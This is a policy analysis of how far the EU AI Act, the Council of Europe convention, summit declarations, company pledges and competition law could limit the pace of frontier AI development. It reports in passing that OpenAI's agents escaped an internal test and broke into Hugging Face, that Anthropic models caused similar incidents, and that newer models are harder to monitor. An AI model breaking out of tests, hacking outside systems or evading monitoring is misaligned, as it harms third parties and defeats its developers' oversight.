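So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed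 that they included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions come close to covering development, since the July attack on Hugging Face began in a test inside OpenAI. The exemption for testing doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, but an unplanned escape hardly counts as such a test.

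The procedure for fines isn't finished. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a draft from October under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart a five-year limitation period, up to a total of ten years. This would help with a slow investigation into past conduct, but would be less useful against a company whose next model is due in three months.

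In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups and researchers urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where needed, removal from the market and fines. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify, for example, how much compute a company has used.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an earlier appeal, said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Strict enforcement also carries political risk. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the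 EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price".

### The nearest thing to a brake

The Act's general duties don't specify how much risk is too much. Companies can settle that through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that offers a recognised way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter, which is for systemic-risk models, does cover development. Signatories commit to "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable", as quoted by Pistillo.

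Read literally, this could stop a training run. The chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. A signatory's report to the AI Office must describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, and outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months. The chapter covers recursive self-improvement in more detail than the articles of the Act do. Whether any of this applies to a model the company never plans to release depends on the same unsettled question about internal use.

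The weakness is that each provider decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. It goes ahead if its own estimate of the risk is no higher than the level it has declared acceptable. Both figures can differ between providers, and neither refers to time. Suppose two providers develop equally capable models, and each accepts a 0.1% chance that its model will help someone cause a mass-casualty attack. The first estimates the chance at 0.5% and stops. The second uses a different method, gets 0.05% and carries on. Both have kept the commitment. A speed limit would hold both to the same maximum growth, however confident they were.

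The AI Office can push back. Companies have to justify their criteria, and an absurd one could put them in breach of the Act itself. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make them apply the Code coherently. In time this could bring the estimates and the acceptable levels closer together. The result would be a shared checkpoint, which is at most a conditional speed limit. (Companies that tried to agree on a common rate among themselves would run into EU competition law.)

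A signatory can also leave the Code, because under Article 53 a provider that doesn't follow it can show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the law. A company that regretted its promise to stop development could propose something weaker, and the Commission would have to show that the substitute was inadequate. Companies do have some reason to stay, since Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

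### Who signed

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has accepted the commitment on acceptable risk but not the parts on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign because, Euronews (2025) reported, it believes the Code restricts innovation and "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

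The main Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Z.ai, have not signed the Code, the only European text that makes further development conditional on risk. They haven't broken any rule. There is no deadline for signing, and the European Commission expects companies outside the Code to show compliance by other means, as Meta must.

### A Chinese laboratory with no European office

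Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou with no staff or property in the EU trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold. The Commission can do very little during training. The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it, but a laboratory that hasn't yet decided to offer the model in Europe can argue that it isn't a provider.

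The laboratory then publishes the weights for anyone to download, including Europeans. If it does so as part of its business, for example to attract customers to its paid service, it has placed the model on the EU market, even though the download is free. The open-source exception doesn't apply above the threshold unless the laboratory successfully contests the presumption of systemic risk. The laboratory now has the full set of duties and must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the documentation and deals with the AI Office.

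A developer stays responsible for its model when others build it into products, unless its licence explicitly excludes distribution in the European Union, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. Under such a licence, the duties would pass to any European company that built the model into a product anyway, and that company would probably know little about how the developer trained it.

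If there is no such clause, the Commission can require the training and test records, a risk assessment and reports of serious incidents. Because the weights are public, it can also test the model without the laboratory's help, an advantage it lacks with a closed American model. If the tests reveal a serious risk, it can request safeguards or withdrawal and fine the laboratory for refusing.

Withdrawing the model at this point does little, because the laboratory can take down its own download page but copies will remain on thousands of computers inside and outside the EU. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would depend on cooperation from China. The Commission's main leverage is over the laboratory's future business in the EU and over European companies that want to use its models without legal trouble. That leverage may not be enough to influence a developer that earns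 most of its money in China.

The Commission cannot at any stage stop the laboratory from training the next model, using it for AI research in Hangzhou or releasing it outside the EU, though China has its own rules on release. If the laboratory had trained as efficiently as DeepSeek, it might have used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would then have to produce little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, unless the Commission designated the model.

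### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first treaty on AI designed to be legally binding. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States (under President Biden) were among the first to sign, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. Signatories must ratify the convention to become parties, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members.

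The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's rules directly or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". Canada and Japan could therefore both ratify it and impose quite different duties on their developers.

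States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope. The convention also excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception is broader than anything comparable in the AI Act. It might cover a test in which agents break into other people's computers, but it wouldn't cover a fast and uneventful training run.

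One article requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with the convention's values. A state could comply by making the assessment and deciding against a ban. The provision is about uses, such as mass surveillance, so at most it could lead to a red line on such uses.

The convention sets no fines. Each party oversees compliance in its own territory, reports to a conference on what it has done, and settles disputes by negotiation. China did not take part in the drafting and isn't a signatory. It could join only after the convention takes effect, and only if invited with the consent of every existing party.

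### The five tests applied

| Test | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Binding? | The Act is, with fines. The Code's commitment on development is voluntary. | Only on states that ratify, and without penalties. |
| Limits development? | Barely. Risk duties reach back to the development of models that come to market, but set no maximum rate. | No. It leaves out most research before use. |
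| Same for all frontier developers? | The Act's duties are the same for all that supply the EU. Under the Code, each company judges its own risk. | No. Each state decides how to treat private companies. |
| Reaches Chinese laboratories? | Only for models they make available in the EU, with doubtful enforcement. None of the main ones has signed the Code. | No. |
| Can anyone check compliance? | Partly. The Commission can demand records and test models on the market, but not reliably find unreleased ones. | Only through reports by the states themselves. |

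The EU could improve its result on the second test by changing the law. The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold itself, but bringing unreleased models clearly under the Act, or capping their growth, would take new legislation. Even then, the EU's leverage over a foreign laboratory would depend on that laboratory wanting to do business in Europe. An American developer with many European customers might accept a slower pace to keep them, but a Chinese developer could give up the European market and continue at full speed. If it published its weights, many Europeans would use its models anyway.

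## Multilateral declarations and bodies, and what they bind China to

European law is binding but has little power over Chinese laboratories. Most global instruments on AI oblige China to do very little, though it has endorsed many of them. None of them requires the Chinese or American government to slow AI development. The closest is a voluntary promise that companies made in Seoul in 2024, which three Chinese companies have joined.

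### Attending, endorsing and being bound

A headline that China has "signed up" to something on AI can mean that it attended a forum, endorsed a text, or signed or ratified a treaty. Sending people to a forum commits a government to nothing. A government endorses a text by letting the organisers list it as a supporter or by joining a consensus. This is a political promise, so other governments can complain if it is broken, but no court can enforce it. A treaty binds a state only once the state has ratified it, or consented in an equivalent way, and the treaty has entered into force. A state usually signs earlier, which obliges it only not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

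Companies and governments also sign separately, so a pledge signed by Z.ai or a declaration signed by the Chinese government commits only the party that signed it.

| Instrument | Does China take part? | Has China endorsed it? | Does it legally bind China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes, in the summit | No | No |
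| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Three Chinese companies do | Not open to governments | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| G7 code of conduct and OECD reporting | No | No | No |
| International network of AI safety institutes | No | No | No |
| UN resolutions, scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Yes | Yes | No |
| G20 Carolina Principles, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
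| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Yes, as founder and host | Yes | Ratified; binding once in force |

### Four summits

China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together while each developed its own policies. The declaration cites AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change" only as a reason to hurry research on the risks. China was not part of a separate plan, announced at the summit, for governments to test models before release.

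At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders adopted a declaration on international cooperation. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as parties, but not China. Ministers from a larger group of 27 countries and the EU then took on the more concrete task of developing shared risk thresholds for frontier AI and identifying when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks", such as helping someone acquire biological weapons or evading human oversight. China was not among the 27, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

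The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds, which could have become the basis for a common checkpoint. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that deals mostly with access, jobs and energy use. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

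At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including China and, once again, the United States, endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. It lists voluntary initiatives and doesn't require anyone to restrain a developer. China and the United States have each endorsed three of the four summits' declarations, but the only ones they both endorsed were those from Bletchley and New Delhi. China was not part of the one attempt to set common thresholds.

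### The Seoul commitments

On the opening day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, each company had until the Paris summit to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the companies also promised to assess risks at every stage of a model's life and to keep investing in their ability to test for them.

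The important clause requires each company to define the threshold at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". In the extreme case, if its safeguards cannot keep the risks below that threshold, the company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in MLex, 2025). Because the promise covers development, it could stop a training run before there was a model to release. None of the summit declarations contains a commitment as strong.

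Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was one of the original 16 signatories, and the UK government presented the promise as one by leading companies "including from China and the UAE". The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations were added on 7 February 2025, and MLex reported a significant increase in Chinese names, including MiniMax. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the three Chinese companies among the 20 that have signed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not signed.

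#### Why self-set thresholds do not add up to a common limit

Each company sets its own thresholds, as under the EU's Code of Practice. Tech Monitor reported that when the companies signed, they had no common, precise definition of these thresholds, though they pledged to take advice from governments or independent watchdogs. The text suggests consulting each company's home government, so Z.ai would presumably consult the Chinese government and OpenAI the US government.

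The most capable model defines the frontier, so if every company keeps its promise to stop developing at a certain capability level, the frontier stops at the highest of those levels. That level belongs to the company with the loosest threshold or the best safeguards. Suppose three companies would stop at 180, 190 and 210 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier would keep moving for more than two years after the first company stopped. If the others could keep up that pace without it, the first company would have given up its position without delaying the frontier at all. If one capable company hasn't signed, the promise sets no upper limit. Like any checkpoint, the thresholds also don't limit how fast companies can progress below them.

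The thresholds are also hard to compare. A company may define them by a model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people will use the model. Some can shift as the industry advances. In Meta's 2025 framework, the critical level depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables that outcome. Such a threshold makes sense for a single company, since holding back adds little safety when the danger is already public. But if every company used one, the first to release a model with a dangerous ability would loosen the limit for all the others.

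The ministers' plan for shared thresholds would have dealt with some of these problems. If all 20 companies had to stop at 180 points unless the agreed safeguards were in place, none would lose ground to another signatory by stopping, though a developer outside the group could still overtake them. The companies would also need an outside body to measure the 180 points, and the commitments don't provide one.

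#### What outsiders found when they checked

By December 2025, METR's list of published frontier safety frameworks contained 12 companies, all of which had signed in Seoul. The other eight signatories were missing, including the three Chinese ones, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. These three may have had internal rules, but they had promised to publish them before the Paris summit in February 2025.

SaferAI, the organisation that had pressed Brussels for early enforcement, scored the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate, and they generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without these thresholds,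 an outsider can't tell when a company's promise to stop should take effect, even with complete access to the model.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, graded companies on their safety practices. It gave Zhipu an F and no company better than a C+. It acknowledged that its criteria favour voluntary disclosure, whereas Chinese companies operate under more government regulation. The F is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders can check little about Zhipu's models than that the models are unsafe.

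In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its safety documentation only weeks later. The company said it was honouring its commitments, and the dispute went no further because the Seoul text gives nobody the authority to settle it.

These checks cover only documents, so they couldn't establish whether a company had ever come close to one of its thresholds. That requires access to unreleased models. The Seoul commitments cover development and reach some Chinese laboratories, but they fail the other three tests: they aren't binding, they don't apply the same limit to everyone, and outsiders can't check compliance.

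### Codes and institutes without China

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. The code lists 11 voluntary actions, including testing for risks before and after release, reporting incidents and securing models against theft. The accompanying principles rule out developing systems that pose unacceptable risks to safety and human rights, but don't define "unacceptable". Nothing in the code refers to the speed of AI development.

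Since February 2025, companies have been able to report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on how they apply the code. The OECD published the first 20 reports that April, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but none from the main Chinese developers. Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the reports. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. A Chinese company could still choose to apply the code, but its government had no part in writing it.

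The AI safety institutes also have an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members run joint tests and compare methods, which could one day help inspectors agree on how capable a model is. The network can't demand access to a model or delay one. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name in favour of "measurement, evaluation and science". China has set up a counterpart to the national institutes but is not a member of the network.

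### The United Nations

China and the United States have supported each other's UN resolutions on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American text on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus, with China among its sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese text on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity, with the United States among its sponsors. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI, and both are recommendations. The American one calls for an end to the use of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, which is close to a red line on uses but does not apply to training.

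In August 2025 the Assembly settled the rules for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Their annual report summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments and other interested groups, first held in July 2026.

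Neither body can adopt a speed limit. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that the UN's initiatives "cannot lead to hard law AI regulation" and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The panel could still help a future agreement, for example by assessing how fast AI is automating its own development. Governments might accept such an estimate more readily from the panel than from Anthropic or a Chinese ministry.

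### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The organisers left the choice of red lines to governments but offered examples, such as bans on giving AI control over nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance.

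One of their examples, a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, bears directly on the pace of development. Yao, Zhang, Hinton and Bengio had already endorsed a similar ban at a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. Such a ban would prevent a runaway process that nobody had approved, but a company that approved every step could still let its models improve one another as fast as its chips allowed. To limit the pace, the rule would also have to specify how often a company may approve a step, as Amodei's proposed waiting period does.

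The appeal has had no visible effect on governments. Two days after it was published, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised control of AI by international bodies. The New Delhi Declaration set no red lines. In August 2026, Magliveras found no sign that anybody at the UN was negotiating an agreement, and there was still none by early December, weeks before the deadline.

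### The Carolina Principles

On 2 September 2026, ministers of the G20, which includes the United States and China, met in Chapel Hill and adopted non-binding guidelines that lean towards faster AI development. The US commerce secretary said all members endorsed them, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) also counts China and Russia among the supporters.

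The adopted text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), never mentions AI. It covers emerging technologies in general and consists of aims, such as funding research, exempting supervised experiments from some regulations and speeding up permits for pilot projects. Ministers want policies that promote innovation "by accelerating scientific and technological development". They also say governments should consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when weighing regulation. The argument for pacing is the reverse, that the main harm comes from moving too soon.

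But the G20 principles don't forbid a speed limit. The Star describes them as a call to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, which goes further than the text does. The ministers prefer to use existing rules "where appropriate" and to focus new ones on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. Each country keeps control of its own policy. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington that favours talks on pacing, suggests that loss of control over AI could count as a novel concern. This is a possible reading, though hardly what the US government intended when it proposed the text. A government that refused to impose a limit could still quote the principles in its defence.

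### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's own initiative, is the only body discussed here that is based on a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI.

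#### Members and ratification

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 members WAICO had by August. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Pakistan and South Africa. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, says most members have limited technical capabilities. In November the Chinese foreign ministry said WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

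The United States and the EU have stayed out, so China is the only member with laboratories near the frontier. Ludovika attributes their absence to US hostility to AI regulation and to the EU's different approach under its own law.

The founding agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. The NPC Standing Committee's decision, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence and attaches no reservations. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November that Russia's prime minister had then signed a decree accepting the agreement.

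It is less clear whether a third state has ratified the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November both as the date the agreement enters into force and as the date the Russian decree took effect. The date seems more likely to be the decree's, since a Russian decree cannot bring the agreement into force without a third ratification.

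#### Powers

According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need AI technology with those that supply it, training people in poorer countries, encouraging open-source development and aligning "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". Members also aim to address AI's risks together. The clause on development strategies comes closest to addressing the pace of AI. Members could in principle use it to coordinate a slowdown, but the foreign ministry says WAICO will focus on cooperation with developing countries, so that they share in the benefits of AI.

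The organization has a Council, in which every member has a seat, and a Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only those 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough. As Magliveras describes the rules, China has no veto, so other members could outvote it.

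With only three ratifications, two states would form a quorum. Magliveras calculates that one vote could then carry a decision, though this works only if the other state abstains, since one vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds. The voting rule doesn't settle whether a decision on AI policy would bind the members. Magliveras thinks WAICO could in future produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, but he mentions no inspectors or penalties in the agreement. A member can leave with a year's notice.

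Once in force, the agreement will be the only instrument in the table that legally binds China. The clearest obligation Magliveras describes is paying the annual contributions. If the Council adopted a binding cap on AI development, the cap would slow China and leave the United States free to continue. The limits on American companies that Washington has refused would do the reverse.

Xi Jinping told the conference that launched WAICO that people should ensure AI is "always under human control", according to the Center for American Progress, which notes that his remarks on openness received more attention. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His argument is strong when the question is who benefits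 from AI, but a speed limit depends mainly on the two countries where the frontier companies are, and only one of them has joined WAICO.

### What soft instruments can achieve

Defenders of non-binding texts can point to rules that began as voluntary promises. In 2024 the Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice now includes a similar commitment for developers of the most capable models, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks. The law could build on documents and terms that companies already used. A cap on AI progress would also need agreed terms, starting with which models count as frontier models and how to measure their capabilities.

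The summits have also contributed to a scientific consensus. Bletchley led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence chaired by Bengio, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments, including China's. Officials and scientists who meet every year also get to know their counterparts. This may have made it easier for the US and China to agree on their incident channel in September 2026, though that would be hard to prove.

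Critics reply that contact and shared terms have not slowed any training run. Magliveras describes the UN as "lost in myriad meaningless (but highly paid) discussions". The record since 2023 also suggests a trade-off between broad membership and specific content. The texts that both Washington and Beijing endorsed are general enough to suit almost any policy, while more specific work on thresholds and testing has proceeded without China. A non-binding text can also delay a binding one if governments cite it as evidence that they have already acted.

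A weak agreement can precede a binding one. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not cap any chemical. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits on the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals. But by then the US government wanted a cap and the largest manufacturer had come to support one, whereas neither the US nor the Chinese government has asked for a limit on the pace of AI development.

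*Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper based on 714 documents from the UN, the OECD, NATO and the World Trade Organization, recommends that governments cooperate in specific domains and build on practical results, without first having to agree on broad principles. A suitable first project for pacing AI development might be a common test of how much AI research a model can do without human help. The Seoul ministers chose the right kind of task when they set out to define shared thresholds, but they would need China's participation to finish it.

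## Company pledges and the competition law that stands in the way of a joint limit

The companies that build frontier AI could slow down without waiting for a government. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so briefly in 2026, and six American companies have promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. But no group of companies has agreed on a common pace of development. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and an agreement to slow down together may break competition law in both the EU and the United States.

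### Slowing down alone

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed development more generally, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy lasted two weeks. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and it began releasing Astra six days later. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic, whose models had caused similar but less severe incidents, suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks over the summer.

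Anthropic later postponed pretraining from November to January because Amodei wanted better safeguards in place before the company trained a stronger model, not because of an incident, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. At 14 index points a year, a six-week delay would set Anthropic back only about 1.6 points, even if its other research made up none of the lost time.

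These pauses were short or partial, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic once promised more in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed it to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready for a more capable model, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing uses up that lead, so a company following this policy cannot hold back for long unless its rivals do too.

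In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter had already asked all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months, as Nicholas Felstead, a competition-law specialist at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. Each may have believed that it was more careful than its competitors and that continuing was therefore the responsible choice.

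Holding back doesn't always bring a company an obvious financial loss. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced the delay. Investors may value caution, or they may not have expected six weeks to matter, and one day's trading isn't enough to tell which.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to doing so. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings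 but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

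A team of six from Apollo has four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

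Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none can read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

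The evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Aditya Sinha points out in The New Indian Express that bank examiners, Amodei's model for the scheme, work for the supervisor, not the bank. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and negotiate what they may see. This arrangement can still reveal a good deal, as METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic did. But neither company has promised to keep its progress below a particular rate, so evaluators have no limit to check. No Chinese developer has joined the scheme.

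### The White House Accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after dismissing the calls for a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

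The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

- monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and ensuring that they do not hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator that checks them too
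- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The Accord covers more of AI development than most of the EU's AI Act does, because it applies to training even if the company never sells the model. But it sets no upper limit on compute, capability or the use of AI in research.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord sets up neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". All six companies are American, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly supplies chips. The Accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as part of its commitments under the Accord.

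### What European competition law prohibits

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to cap their training compute, they would be limiting technical development and probably investment. The article would apply even if they signed the agreement in California, because it covers agreements that restrict competition within the EU.

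The European Commission applied this rule in July 2021 to Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Their diesel cars removed nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and a larger tank allowed more cleaning between refills. At technical meetings from 2009 to 2014, the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel before a refill. Each then knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had not fixed any prices, and this was the first cartel decision the Commission had based on technical development alone.

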